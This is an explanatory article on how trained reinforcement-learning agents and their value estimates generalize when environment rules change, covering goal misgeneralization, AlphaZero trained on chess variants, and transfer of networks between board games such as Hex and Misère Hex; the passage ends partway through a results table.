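# How learned goals and evaluations generalize when environment rules change

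## What a rule change alters in a trained agent

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by letting it act in an environment and giving it numerical rewards based on the results. The environment may be a board game, a simulated maze or a conversation. Over many attempts, the agent learns how to act and estimates which situations lead to reward, so its behaviour and estimates both fit the rules it trained under. Those rules can later change. For example, a chess piece may gain a move, a corridor may close, or a position that used to win may now lose. Researchers on generalization study how the agent behaves after such changes and whether its estimates and aims still make sense.

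### States, rewards and values

Most of this work describes an environment as a Markov decision process, which Murphy (2024) sets out in detail in *Reinforcement Learning*. At every step the environment is in some state s, such as the position on a chessboard together with whose turn it is, and the agent chooses an action a. The dynamics, p(s′ | s, a), give the probability of each possible next state s′, and the reward function, R(s, a), gives the number that the agent receives. In a game, the reward function encodes the win condition, typically by giving 1 for winning and 0 for every move before that. The agent's policy, π(a | s), gives the probability that it chooses each action in each state.

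The value function, V(s), is the agent's estimate of how much reward will follow from a state. Delay makes a reward count for less: each step of waiting multiplies it by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. The Bellman equation links the value of a state to the values of its successors. In words, a state is worth the reward for the next action plus the discounted worth of the state that comes next, averaged over the actions the policy may pick and the states the dynamics may produce. In symbols:

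Vπ(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) Vπ(s′) ]

If the agent always takes the best action available, a maximum replaces the average over actions:

V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

A learned value estimate combines the reward, the dynamics and the expected continuation into one number, from which their separate contributions can't be recovered. The estimate can therefore become wrong even when the reward function stays the same. Chess players use this kind of evaluation when they count a rook as five pawns. A rook scores nothing by itself, and its value depends on how it moves and the play that follows. This is why the piece values of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game program, shift when the rules of movement change.

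AlphaZero learned by self-play, meaning it trained on games against itself. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) note in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that other players can be treated mathematically as part of the dynamics. On that view, a value function learned by self-play also depends on the particular opponent it was trained against, which was a recent version of the agent itself.

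An agent's goal is the outcome that its behaviour steers towards across many situations, and it may differ from the reward function the agent trained on.

### A broken bridge

An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 is at a fork. A goal with a reward of 1 is two steps away over a bridge or four steps away by road. The agent receives the reward on the step that enters the goal, so the bridge square, one step from the goal, has a value of 1.0. From the fork, the bridge route is therefore worth 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.9. The three road squares, counting back from the goal, have values of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.81, so the road is worth 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729 from the fork. The trained agent correctly takes the bridge.

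Then the bridge breaks. The agent can still step onto the bridge square, but its next step ends the episode with no reward. The reward for reaching the goal is still 1, but one entry in the dynamics has changed, which lowers the true value of the bridge square from 1.0 to 0.

An agent that looks one step ahead and uses its old values compares 0.9 × 1.0 for the bridge with 0.9 × 0.81 for the road, so it walks onto the bridge. A correct copy of the new rules would not change this choice, because the step from the fork to the bridge square works as it did before. To choose the road, the agent has to look two steps ahead with the new rules. The bridge route is then worth 0, while two steps along the road lead to a square with a stored value of 0.9, which makes the road worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 from the fork.

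This is a small example of tree search. The agent uses the known rules to look ahead through possible moves, then uses its value function to score the positions where the search stops. Within the depth of the search, computed consequences replace stored estimates. Beyond that depth, the agent still depends on its old estimates, and the one it used here, 0.9 for the middle of the road, happened to still be correct. If the break had been ten steps away, a two-step search would have missed it.

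Someone who knows the new rules can also correct the values directly. Value iteration, as Murphy describes it, applies the right-hand side of the Bellman equation to every state and repeats, and each sweep shrinks the largest remaining error to at most γ times its previous size. Here the first sweep sets the bridge square to 0 but leaves the fork at 0.9, because the fork's value is still computed from the old bridge value. The next sweep lowers the fork to 0.729. The method requires knowing the rules and having few enough states to sweep through, and chess has too many.

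An agent that doesn't have the rules has to fall to learn about the change. A common learning method moves the value of a state a fraction of the way towards what actually followed. If that fraction is a tenth, two falls lower the bridge square's value to 0.81, which makes the two routes equally good by the agent's estimate. After a third fall, it chooses the road.

Psychologists have long tested rats on similar problems. In *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (2017), Russek, Momennejad and colleagues simulated two of the maze tasks, which date back to Edward Tolman. In the detour task, an agent learns the shortest path to a reward and then finds a barrier across it. In the latent learning task, it explores an empty maze and only then learns where the reward is. In both tasks, agents that rely on stored values need new experience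 of the route before they can choose correctly, while agents that compute values from a model of the maze can do so at once. Russek and colleagues stress that this difference is one of kind and that faster learning would not remove it.

An ordinary value function combines the agent's estimate of rewards with its forecast of what it will encounter, and successor features partly separate the two. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes each step by a list of features φ and writes the reward as a weighted sum of them, φ·w. The value of an action is then ψ·w, where ψ is the discounted total of each feature that the agent expects to meet under its current policy. If only the reward changes, as when a prize moves, only the weights w need relearning. If a bridge breaks, the weights are still correct but the forecast ψ is wrong. Russek and colleagues found the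 same pattern in the simplest version, which stores expected future visits to each state. It adapts to a new reward but fails to adapt to many changes in which states lead to which. Even for a new reward the separation is limited, because ψ forecasts where the old policy would go, and the new reward may require a different policy.

### Starting state, dynamics and win condition

A rule change can alter where play begins, what each action does, or what counts as success. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses "task generalisation" for cases where only the reward function changes and "dynamics generalisation" for cases where only the dynamics change. Kirk and colleagues also include changes to the starting state and to what the agent observes, such as new colours or a new camera angle.

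A new starting state doesn't change the true value of any position, because the Bellman equation doesn't depend on where the agent starts, so a policy that was optimal everywhere remains optimal. But trained networks are seldom optimal everywhere. Their estimates come from the positions visited in training, and a new start can put the agent in a region where both its policy and its values are unreliable. It can also reveal what goal the agent was pursuing. In the video game CoinRun, for instance, agents that had always found the coin at the far end of the level ran past it when experimenters put it elsewhere.

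When the dynamics change, an agent's learned values become wrong for any state from which it can reach a changed transition, but its policy may still be correct. If the road had collapsed and the bridge had held, the agent's value for the road would have been badly wrong, but its choice at the fork would still have been correct. A goal such as reaching the prize still makes sense under new dynamics and only needs new means, while a goal that was only a means, such as getting onto the bridge, no longer serves a purpose.

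When the win condition changes, what the agent has learned about how the world moves stays accurate, but its values are wrong because they add up the old rewards. Suppose the bridge is sound, the old goal now gives a reward of 0, and the last square of the road gives a reward of 1. The old policy takes the agent safely across the bridge to the old goal, where it gets nothing. Deeper search helps only if it uses the new reward function; with the old one, the agent reaches the old goal more reliably. Kirk and colleagues point out that where the reward varies, designers often have to give the policy an indication of the current one, because otherwise no single policy could succeed in every case. If nothing in its input has changed, even a more capable network could not detect that the old objective no longer applies.

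Few test environments isolate a single kind of change. Of the 55 in the survey by Kirk and colleagues, 42 varied the starting state, 20 the reward and 19 the dynamics. Only one varied the dynamics alone, and none varied the reward alone.

Experiments also differ in whether the agent is trained further under the new rules. In zero-shot transfer it is not, although an agent with memory may still adjust within an episode. In fine-tuning, the network continues to train. Poor zero-shot performance followed by quick recovery during fine-tuning suggests that much of the old learning was usable, which the zero-shot score alone would not show.

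### Incompetence and wrong goals

An agent that does badly under new rules may no longer do anything competent, which is a capability failure, or it may still act competently but pursue a goal its designers did not intend, which is goal misgeneralization.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both in a single task. An agent in a three-dimensional world must visit coloured spheres in an order it does not know at first. During training, a partner bot visits them in the correct order, and the agent learns to follow it. When the experimenters flip the agent's view upside down, it gets stuck near the top of the map, which is a capability failure. When they swap the partner for one that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent still avoids obstacles but follows the new partner and collects repeated penalties, even though it can observe its past reward. Standing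 still or moving at random would usually have scored 0 or 1, so the agent did worse than if it had not moved.

This can happen when an agent learns a proxy goal, which calls for nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but different behaviour elsewhere. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, formalize the proxy goal as a second reward function over the same environment. Following the partner and visiting the spheres in order earned the same reward during training, so the training reward could not separate the two goals. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, gives a definition in which the agent behaves as a maximizer of the true reward R only in training, but as a maximizer of some other reward R′ both in training and afterwards.

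Scores are a poor guide to which failure has occurred. The usual measure is the generalization gap, the average return in training minus the average return in testing. Kirk and colleagues warn that a policy acting at random is likely to have a gap of zero, and that the size of the gap may mean little when the reward functions in training and testing are not comparable. Reward also measures progress towards only one goal, so an agent that walks efficiently to the wrong square gets the same score of zero as an agent stuck in a corner.

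Separating them requires looking at behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) did this in a small gridworld by comparing how probable a path was under two explanations. One was a mixture of agents, each heading for some square of the grid, and the other was a mixture of "devices", policies that optimize nothing. The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so a lower figure means a better explanation.

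| Path | Reaches the goal? | Agent mixture | Device mixture | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same start and goal as in training | Yes | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved; walks to its old square | No | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Start moved; gets stuck | No | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Start and goal moved; succeeds | Yes | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The two middle rows have the same score but opposite diagnoses. However, the method is hard to apply widely. Langosco and colleagues concede that a useful prior over possible goals is hard to define and that the computation soon becomes intractable in larger environments.

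Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as goal-directed behaviour that earns low reward in the new setting. Shah and colleagues also require that the agent be capable of the intended task there, meaning that a little tuning would teach it the task much faster than training from scratch. If an agent goes to the old square and could not find the new one even with practice, its failure is goal misgeneralization under the first definition but a capability failure under the second. Neither definition requires the network to represent a goal explicitly.

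Capability failures and goal misgeneralization have different remedies, so it matters which one has occurred. Langosco and colleagues suggest that capabilities correspond roughly to understanding the dynamics, and goals to the reward function. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) builds on this and argues that, if an agent plans with a learned model of the world, a better model of the dynamics would probably reduce capability failures. But if the agent's model of the reward is biased, the same improvement could make goal misgeneralization worse, because the agent would plan more effectively for the wrong goal.

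The correspondence is only rough, as the broken bridge shows. An agent that steps onto the bridge and gets no reward may still be heading for the goal with an outdated estimate of the route. It may equally have learned to head for the bridge, which in training always came just before the reward. Its path and score would be the same in both cases, but placing it on the last square of the road, one step from the goal, would distinguish them. An agent with outdated estimates would step forward and collect its reward, while an agent whose goal is the bridge would turn back.

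## AlphaZero trained on nine altered versions of chess

Researchers can find out how much a good evaluation changes when a rule changes by training a new agent under each set of rules and comparing what the agents learn. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues, 2020) did this for chess, for the purpose of game design. Top-level chess produces many draws and relies heavily on memorized openings, and until then people could judge a proposed rule only after many players had used it for years. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the paper, assessed the games that AlphaZero played under nine new rules.

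| Variant | Rule change |
|---|---|
| No-castling | Nobody may castle |
| No-castling (10) | Nobody may castle in the first ten moves |
| Pawn one square | Pawns lose their two-square first move |
| Stalemate=win | Stalemating the opponent wins the game |
| Torpedo | Pawns may advance two squares from anywhere |
| Semi-torpedo | Pawns may advance two squares from their first two ranks |
| Pawn-back | Pawns may also step one square back, but not behind their starting rank |
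| Pawn-sideways | Pawns may also step one square sideways |
| Self-capture | Players may capture their own pieces |

Eight of these rules change the dynamics, and Stalemate=win changes the win condition. A stalemate occurs when the player to move is not in check but has no legal move. In ordinary chess, which the study calls classical, this is a draw. Stalemate=win changes only the score for that ending, so it isolates a change of reward function, which few test environments do.

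### Ten networks trained from scratch

AlphaZero's network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move and a value v between −1 and 1. The value is the expected result for the player to move, where 1 is a win, 0 a draw and −1 a loss. The probabilities are a first guess at which moves are worth searching. They guide a tree search that scores positions with v, and the program plays the move that the search visited most.

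Tomašev and colleagues trained ten networks from scratch, one for classical chess and one for each variant. They used the same settings for all ten, with a million training steps and 800 search simulations per move in the training games, and did not tune them for any variant. They could not measure how strong each network was because the variants had no established opponents, so they assumed that the ten were about equally good.

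Each network then played 10,000 games against itself at one second per move and 1,000 at one minute per move. AlphaZero would otherwise tend to repeat the same game, so the experimenters sampled the first 20 plies (a ply is one move by one player) from the moves its search had favoured.

The networks used the new rules heavily. In Pawn-sideways, 99.6% of the fast games contained a sideways pawn move, and such moves made up 11.4% of all moves. In Torpedo, 94% of games contained a two-square advance that classical chess forbids. In Stalemate=win, 37.2% of the decisive games ended in stalemate, but this overstates how often AlphaZero needed the rule to win, because it often stalemated its opponent when it could have checkmated instead. Both endings earned the same reward, and because training used no discount factor, a quicker win earned nothing extra.

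Some games began from fixed openings, which shows how a rule change can alter the value of a single position. The Chigorin Defence is slightly inferior but playable for Black in classical chess. In Pawn-sideways, White won every game from it in a small sample at one minute per move, a result that Tomašev and colleagues call preliminary. The effect of a rule also varied between openings. Stalemate=win made the Dutch Defence worse for Black but did not make the Chigorin harder to defend.

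### Piece values as a measure of the shift

AlphaZero's value v comes out of a deep network that contains no list of piece values. To get one, Tomašev and colleagues fitted a much cruder evaluation to the results of the 10,000 fast games:

g(s) = tanh(w·d)

For pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, d lists the number the player to move has minus the number the opponent has. It also contains a constant 1, which allows for the advantage of having the move. Each entry has a weight in w, and the function tanh maps the weighted sum to between −1 and 1, the same scale as the result of a game. The fitted weights minimize the average squared difference between g(s) and the actual result. Dividing every weight by the pawn's weight then gives the piece values in pawns.

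| Variant | Pawn | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 1 | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 |
| Pawn-sideways | 1 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |
| Torpedo | 1 | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| Stalemate=win | 1 | 2.95 | 3.13 | 4.76 | 8.96 |

Suppose a player can give up a knight for two pawns. In classical chess the trade loses 3.05 − 2 = 1.05 pawns. In Torpedo it loses only 0.25, and in Pawn-sideways it gains 2 − 1.8 = 0.2. A player who used classical values in Pawn-sideways would refuse this trade and gladly let the opponent make it. Kramnik noticed that AlphaZero often chose to play with two pawns against a piece, which agrees with the estimate.

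One of Kramnik's endgames shows why the new rule makes pawns so much stronger. A white pawn is one step from promotion, but a black rook is ready to stop it, and in classical chess White would lose. Under the new rule, the pawn moves sideways to the next file, the rook follows, the pawn moves sideways again, and Black can no longer stop it from becoming a queen.

In Pawn-sideways, the main change in material values is that pawns are worth more relative to the other pieces. The larger pieces keep roughly their old proportions, with a queen worth 3.3 knights compared with 3.1 in classical chess. A classical player could adapt to this crude scale by correcting little more than the value of a pawn, but material is only part of an evaluation. Kramnik called Pawn-sideways the most "alien" of the variants, because pawns that can step sideways leave no permanent weaknesses to attack, and much of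 classical strategy consists of creating and attacking such weaknesses.

The values for Stalemate=win stay much closer to the classical ones, and the knight trade still loses 0.95 pawns, though the rook drops from 5.63 to 4.76. That drop is plausibly real, since an extra pawn wins more endgames when stalemate is no longer a draw, but the study gives no margins of error for its piece values. Tomašev and colleagues also caution against treating the values as a gold standard, because AlphaZero's games are longer and less varied than human games.

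### How far opening preferences diverge

Piece values say little about the opening, when both sides still have all their pieces. For that stage, Tomašev and colleagues compared the move probabilities that the networks produce before any search. They sampled 10,000 opening lines from one network, p, and asked how much less probable those lines were under another, q. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

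D(p‖q) = average over lines s drawn from p of [ log p(s) − log q(s) ]

A divergence of zero means identical preferences. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and each additional nat makes a typical line about 2.7 times less probable under q.

With classical chess as p, the divergence was 2.59 nats for Stalemate=win, 5.24 for Self-capture, 11.89 for Torpedo and 24.23 for Pawn-sideways. A typical classical opening line is therefore about 13 times less probable under the Stalemate=win network than under the classical one, and about 33 billion times less probable under the Pawn-sideways network. The second factor is so large because small differences at each ply multiply along the line. Spread over 20 plies, the length used for the study's other opening statistics, it is about 3.4 per ply.

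A network that can also move its pawns sideways has to spread its probability over more moves, so every classical line becomes less likely and the divergence rises, even where the two networks agree about the classical moves. Tomašev and colleagues also don't report the divergence between two networks trained separately on classical chess, so some of the 2.59 nats may be ordinary variation between training runs.

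The comparison also works in only one direction for most variants. If p plays a move that is illegal under q's rules, q gives it a probability of zero and the divergence is infinite. If a variant removes moves, the lines therefore have to come from that variant. Measured that way, No-castling diverged from classical chess by 13.19 nats and Pawn one square by 20.28. Stalemate=win has the same legal moves as classical chess, so the comparison works in both directions, and the divergence in the reverse direction is 2.50 nats.

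Changing what counts as a win thus altered the opening far less than changing how pawns move. When White opens with the usual king's pawn move, the main line of the Stalemate=win network reaches, by move 11, the same position as a well-known drawish line that the classical network strongly favours. This is because stalemates occur in endgames, and their new score affects the value of an opening move only if good play from there leads to a stalemate that the defender can't avoid. Kramnik concluded that the defender almost never needs stalemate to draw. A new pawn move, by contrast, changes the players' options from the start.

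Kramnik had expected the stalemate rule to produce more decisive games and more wins for White. White's average score, counting a draw as half a point, rose from 51.8% to 53.0% in the fast games. In the slow games it rose only from 50.8% to 51.1%, a difference too small to establish with samples of 1,000 games. Torpedo raised White's score to 56.8% in the fast games and 54.0% in the slow games.

### How many more moves a classical player must consider

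Even when the divergence is large, a player trained on one variant might still consider the right moves in another, so Tomašev and colleagues estimated how many more candidate moves the classical player would have to consider.

They first converted a network's move probabilities into a number of candidate moves, exp(H), where H is the entropy of the probabilities. Three equally likely moves give three candidates, and a strong preference for one of them gives fewer. They then combined the classical and variant networks by taking the larger of the two probabilities for each move and rescaling the results to add up to 1. The number of extra candidates the classical player needs is the combined player's number minus its own. For example, if each network splits its probability equally between two moves and the networks have no moves in common, the combined player has four candidates and the classical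 player needs two more.

For Stalemate=win, the number of extra candidates starts at about zero and moves slowly away from it as the opening proceeds. For Pawn one square, the number is higher from the first move, because the new network puts 60% of its probability on four one-square pawn moves that together receive 13% from the classical network. For Torpedo, the number is −1.8 on the first move, because the new network puts 66% of its probability on advancing the queen's pawn, which is already the classical network's most probable move at 38%.

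This measure concerns which moves a player would consider, and a player can consider the right moves but misjudge the resulting positions. A classical player would open a game of Stalemate=win quite well but later score some king-and-pawn versus king endings as draws when they are wins. Tree search with the new win condition would correct this error once it reached the stalemate.

### Piece values from other players and other variants

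Later work estimates piece values for rules that differ more from classical chess. Pav's *Inferring Piece Value in Chess and Chess Variants* (2025) uses millions of games between people on Lichess, a free chess server, and predicts each result from the difference in material, adjusting for the players' ratings. Lichess' *Finding the value of pieces* applies nearly the same method to games played by Fairy-Stockfish, a strong engine for chess variants. Both cover Atomic chess, in which a capture also destroys the capturing piece and every neighbouring piece except pawns.

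| Game | Source of the games | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | AlphaZero self-play (Tomašev and colleagues) | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 |
| Classical | People (Pav) | 2.9 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 9.6 |
| Classical | Stockfish, starting with pieces missing (Pav) | 2.7 | 2.9 | 3.6 | 4.9 |
| Atomic | People (Pav) | 1.9 | 2.5 | 4.9 | 10 |
| Atomic | Fairy-Stockfish (Lichess) | 1.53 | 1.92 | 2.72 | 5.57 |

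The estimates for the queen differ by a factor of almost two, even though the rules are identical within each game. Part of the difference may be real, because the value of a position depends on how play continues, and engines and people play differently. Part may come from the method, because Pav removed pieces from the opening position in the Stockfish experiment and let the engine play on, whereas the imbalances in the human games arose during play. Pav could not explain the gap. Stockfish's queen in classical chess, at 4.9 pawns, is worth even less than AlphaZero's queen in Pawn-sideways, so changing the method can affect these numbers as much as changing the rules. Comparing AlphaZero's variants with each other is safer because the method stayed the same.

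The AlphaZero table sets every pawn to 1, so it would not reveal a large change in how much material affects the result if the pieces kept their values relative to the pawn. In Pav's human games, a queen is worth about ten pawns in both classical and Atomic chess. But an extra queen affects the result by as much as 650 rating points in classical chess and only 222 in Atomic, where position matters more and material less.

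Antichess shows that a new win condition can reverse an evaluation. Players must capture whenever they can, and a player with no legal move on their turn wins, usually by having lost every piece. Pav found negative values for every piece except the king, whose value was close to zero. A rook was worth about −95 rating points between plies 20 and 30 but about +98 between plies 90 and 100, so no fixed value would suit the whole game. Forced captures also change the dynamics, so the reversal can't be attributed to the win condition alone. But the new objective affects almost every exchange of pieces, while the rule change in AlphaZero's stalemate variant matters only in a few endgames that the defender can usually avoid.

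### What happens when the old network plays on

The AlphaZero study measures how much a good evaluation changes when the rules change. It does not measure how badly an evaluation learned under the old rules performs under the new ones, because its main text reports no network trained under one set of rules and played under another. The divergences can't show this either, because two networks may prefer different openings that are equally good, and a network trained on classical chess might avoid many of the errors its learned values would cause if it searched with the new rules.

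Two papers come closer to testing how a trained network handles changed rules, though with networks other than AlphaZero. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports that a network which plays at grandmaster level without search falls towards amateur level in Chess960, where the pieces start in shuffled positions. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) tests a single trained network on Chess960 and on Horde, in which one side has no king and loses if all its pawns are captured.

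## Moving trained networks from one board game to another

The AlphaZero chess study trained a new network for every variant. Transfer experiments instead carry values or network weights from one game into another and measure how well the new player performs, both immediately and after more training. Researchers call it negative transfer when the earlier training makes a player worse than one trained from scratch.

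### Two early ways of carrying values across

A value learned for a tic-tac-toe position can't be applied directly to Othello, because Othello has no matching position. Banerjee and Stone (2007), in *General Game Learning using Knowledge Transfer*, solved this by attaching values to the shape of the game tree. Their program read each game's rules in a formal description language. For each move it could make, it worked out every reply by the opponent and every move it could then make itself, and labelled the resulting positions as wins, losses, draws or unfinished. It then merged branches with the same structure, so that the resulting patterns didn't depend on the board or the number of moves. One such pattern was the fork, where the program can win on its next turn whatever the opponent does.

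Tic-tac-toe produced 12 such patterns. The program gave each one the average learned value of the positions that matched it, on a scale from 0 for a loss to 100 for a win. In a new game, it used these averages as first estimates and then corrected them by playing. The patterns still apply under a new win condition because the program determines what counts as a win from the new rules before it looks up the old value.

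The program then learned small versions of Connect-4, Othello and Go. Against an opponent that took immediate wins, avoided immediate losses and otherwise played at random, it did better in all three games than a learner with no earlier experience. A learner that used the same lookahead without the tic-tac-toe values did better still. It correctly valued a fork at 100, while the tic-tac-toe values put forks between 57 and 63. The tic-tac-toe values helped more than lookahead only in Othello, against a random opponent and against one that played badly near the end of the game. Lookahead assumed sensible replies, whereas the tic-tac-toe values came from games against the same opponents and reflected their weaknesses.

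Kuhlmann and Stone (2007), in *Graph-Based Domain Mapping for Transfer Learning in General Games*, matched games by their rules. Their program turned a rule description into a graph that ignored the names of pieces and squares. It compared this graph with those of games it had already played, after altering them in set ways, such as enlarging the board or inverting the goal. A match showed how the two games differed, and the program chose its starting values accordingly:

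- If only the starting position or the limit on game length had changed, it copied the old values.
- If the goal was inverted, it replaced each old value V with 100 − V.
- If the board was larger, it averaged the old values of the smaller boards contained in it.

In a small checkers game with one piece fewer per side, the copied values gave an advantage that lasted until learning levelled off. In tic-tac-toe with an inverted goal, a program with 10,000 matches of earlier experience stayed ahead of a new learner for about 700 matches. In a miniature chess game moved from a 3×3 to a 4×4 board, transfer helped for the first 1,200 matches. The new learner did better between 2,500 and 4,000 matches, after which it and the program with transferred values performed equally well. Whether transfer looks helpful can therefore depend on when the experimenter measures it.

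### Fitting an old network to a new game

Both early methods stored values for individual positions or patterns. In *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*, Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021) transferred whole AlphaZero-style networks, which output move probabilities and a value.

A convolutional game network receives a position as a stack of grids called channels. One channel might mark the first player's pieces and another the square where the last move ended. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every square, so it works on a board of any size. Many game networks end in layers that require a fixed number of squares, but Soemers and colleagues used the Polygames training software to build networks that are convolutional throughout and pool their results across the board to produce the value.

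Different games may still have different channels. Soemers and colleagues could match channels by meaning because Ludii, a system with more than 500 board games at the time, describes all its games in a common format. For example, the channel for a player's stones in Go corresponds to the one for that player's stones in Hex. If a game has several types of piece, the method matches pieces by name or, if no name matches, by comparing their rules. It then copies the weights of matching channels. Weights for new channels start at zero in zero-shot tests and at random values before fine-tuning.

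The method also has to match moves between the two games. Games in which players only place pieces have one channel for ordinary moves, while games in which pieces travel have 49 channels for different directions and distances. To transfer a network from a placement game to a movement game, the method copies the single channel to all 49. In the opposite direction, almost nothing the network learned about moves carries over.

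This matching ignores win conditions, so if two games differ only in how they are won, the whole network transfers unchanged, including the evaluation it learned for the first game.

Soemers and colleagues trained every model for 20 hours on 8 graphics processors and 80 processor cores. For each zero-shot test, the transferred model played 300 games against a model trained on the target game. Both searched 800 times per move using the target game's rules. The transferred model then trained on the target game for 20 more hours and played the same opponent again. By then it had trained for 40 hours in total and its opponent for only 20, so the second test measures whether earlier training helps when the time spent on it is not counted.

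### Larger boards and undertrained opponents

Seven of the games came in several board sizes. Models moved to a larger board scored above 50% in 25 of 54 zero-shot tests, and models moved to a smaller board did so in none of 54. In Hex, players place stones on hexagonal cells, each trying to connect their own pair of opposite sides of the board. A Hex model trained on the 11×11 board played 300 games on the 19×19 board against the model trained on that size, and won them all. A model trained on Minishogi, a 5×5 version of the Japanese chess game Shogi, won 97% of its games of full Shogi.

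These results don't show that networks learn a game better on small boards. All models trained for the same amount of time, but larger boards slow the network and the game software and usually make games longer. The small-board models had therefore completed more rounds of training, and some large-board models may have been weak opponents.

The Shogi results suggest that this mattered a great deal. Hasami Shogi has one type of piece and no king, yet a model trained on it scored 53% at full Shogi against the same opponent that the Minishogi model beat. That opponent had trained on Shogi for 20 hours, but was apparently no better at it than a model that had never played it. The 97% score therefore reflects the opponent's weakness as much as the transfer.

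Testing against an opponent of fixed strength avoids this problem. Gao, Yan and colleagues (2018), in *A Transferable Neural Network for Hex*, trained networks on recorded games and tested them against MoHex 2.0, an established Hex program. On the 13×13 board, a network trained there won 74.9% of its games, compared with 54.1% for one trained on 9×9. On the 9×9 board, the network trained there won 72.8%, compared with 67.9% for one trained on 13×13. The transferred network's win rate was therefore about 21 percentage points lower than that of the network trained on the test board when moving to a larger board, and about 5 points lower when moving to a smaller one. The Ludii results seem to show the opposite pattern.

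Gao and colleagues also found that move choices transferred better than evaluations. When they kept the 9×9 network's move probabilities but replaced its values with MoHex's own evaluation method, the score on the 13×13 board rose from 54.1% to 63.5%. On the original 9×9 board, the same replacement lowered the score from 72.8% to 68.5%. Move choices may transfer better because a good local move often stays good on a larger board, while a value must summarize the whole position.

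Transfer without further training worked less well after other changes. In the Ludii experiments, models trained on the game Breakthrough never scored above 3% when moved between square and hexagonal boards. Scores were also usually near zero when the win condition changed. One exception was Broken Line, a game about forming diagonal lines, where models moved between versions requiring lines of five and six scored close to 50%. But nearly every comparison in that game stayed near 50% even after fine-tuning, which would also happen if most games were tied.

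### Misère Hex

Misère Hex has the same board and legal moves as ordinary Hex, but the player who connects their two sides loses. Only the reward function changes, as in the Stalemate=win version of chess, but here the change reverses the result of every finished game. The network's input doesn't indicate the change.

Soemers and colleagues moved models trained on five sizes of ordinary Hex board to 11×11 Misère Hex, and moved the Misère model to all five ordinary boards. The transferred model lost every game in all ten zero-shot tests.

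An ordinary Hex model gives a high value to positions where its own chain is nearly complete, but these are often bad positions in Misère Hex, where completing a chain loses. Its move probabilities also favour moves that help it connect. The tree search correctly counts any completed chain it reaches as a loss, but when it stops before the end of the game it relies on the model's old values, which steer it towards connecting. This would be goal misgeneralization if the model was connecting competently, but the win percentages alone can't rule out incompetent play.

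Reversing the sign of the value works for finished positions, because a position worth 1 in ordinary Hex is worth −1 in Misère Hex, but it can fail for unfinished ones. Consider a four-cell board on which Red connects top to bottom and Blue connects left to right. Red has a stone in the top left, Blue has one in the bottom right, and it is Red's turn. In ordinary Hex, Red wins by playing in the bottom left. In Misère Hex, where completing a connection loses, Red wins by playing in the top right, because Blue must then take the last cell and connect left to right. The position is therefore worth 1 to Red in both games.

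In ordinary Hex, Red plays in the bottom left, connects top to bottom and wins. The position is therefore worth 1 to Red, and reversing the sign gives −1. But in Misère Hex, Red can play in the top right. Blue must then take the last cell, which connects left to right, so Blue loses. The position is worth 1 to Red in both games:

Ordinary Hex: V = max(1, −1) = 1

Reversed value: −V = −1

Misère Hex: V = max(−1, 1) = 1

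The old value estimates the result when both players try to connect. Reversing its sign would give the correct value for Misère only if both players still tried to connect, but real Misère players choose different moves. The network's move probabilities would also still favour connecting.

Kuhlmann and Stone used the same kind of reversal for tic-tac-toe, and their program benefited. The reversed values only had to be a useful starting point, since further play could correct them. Kuhlmann and Stone didn't test a program that started with the unreversed values, so their result doesn't show how much the reversal itself contributed.

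Fine-tuning worked much better than one would expect from the zero-shot scores. The table shows how often the models trained on ordinary Hex won at 11×11 Misère Hex against a model trained only on that game. For the results in the last column, Soemers and colleagues reset the final layers before fine-tuning. These layers turn the network's internal features into move probabilities and a value.

| Original Hex board | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | Final layers reset, then fine-tuned |
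|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 0% | 56.7% | 87.3% |
| 9×9 | 0% | 93.7% | 96.3% |
| 11×11 | 0% | 98.3% | 93.0% |
| 13×13 | 0% | 57.3% | 73.3% |
| 19×19 | 0% | 3.3% | 0.7% |

The 11×11 model went from losing every game to winning almost all of them, and it still won 93% when its final layers had to be relearned from scratch, so much of what it had learned was useful for the opposite objective. Its earlier layers may, for instance, detect which stones can be linked, which matters in both games. In the other direction, the Misère model won only 45.3% after fine-tuning on 11×11 Hex, so its earlier training gave it no advantage there.

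### Negative transfer that survives fine-tuning

The 19×19 model in the last row never recovered. Soemers and colleagues found more cases like this when they moved models from Diagonal Hex to ordinary Hex. In Diagonal Hex, two cells connect if a single edge runs from a corner of one to a corner of the other, and touching cells don't count as connected. Before fine-tuning, the Diagonal Hex models won between 9% and 28% of their games on the 19×19 board and lost every game on the other boards.

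Soemers and colleagues published two sets of results for the fine-tuned networks. For the second set, they resized the transferred networks to match their opponents' networks. The networks for these two games were already the same size, so the second set in effect repeats the first. The table gives the win percentage from each set.

| Diagonal Hex board | To 11×11 Hex | To 13×13 Hex | To 19×19 Hex |
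|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 15 and 56 | 99 and 100 | 80 and 100 |
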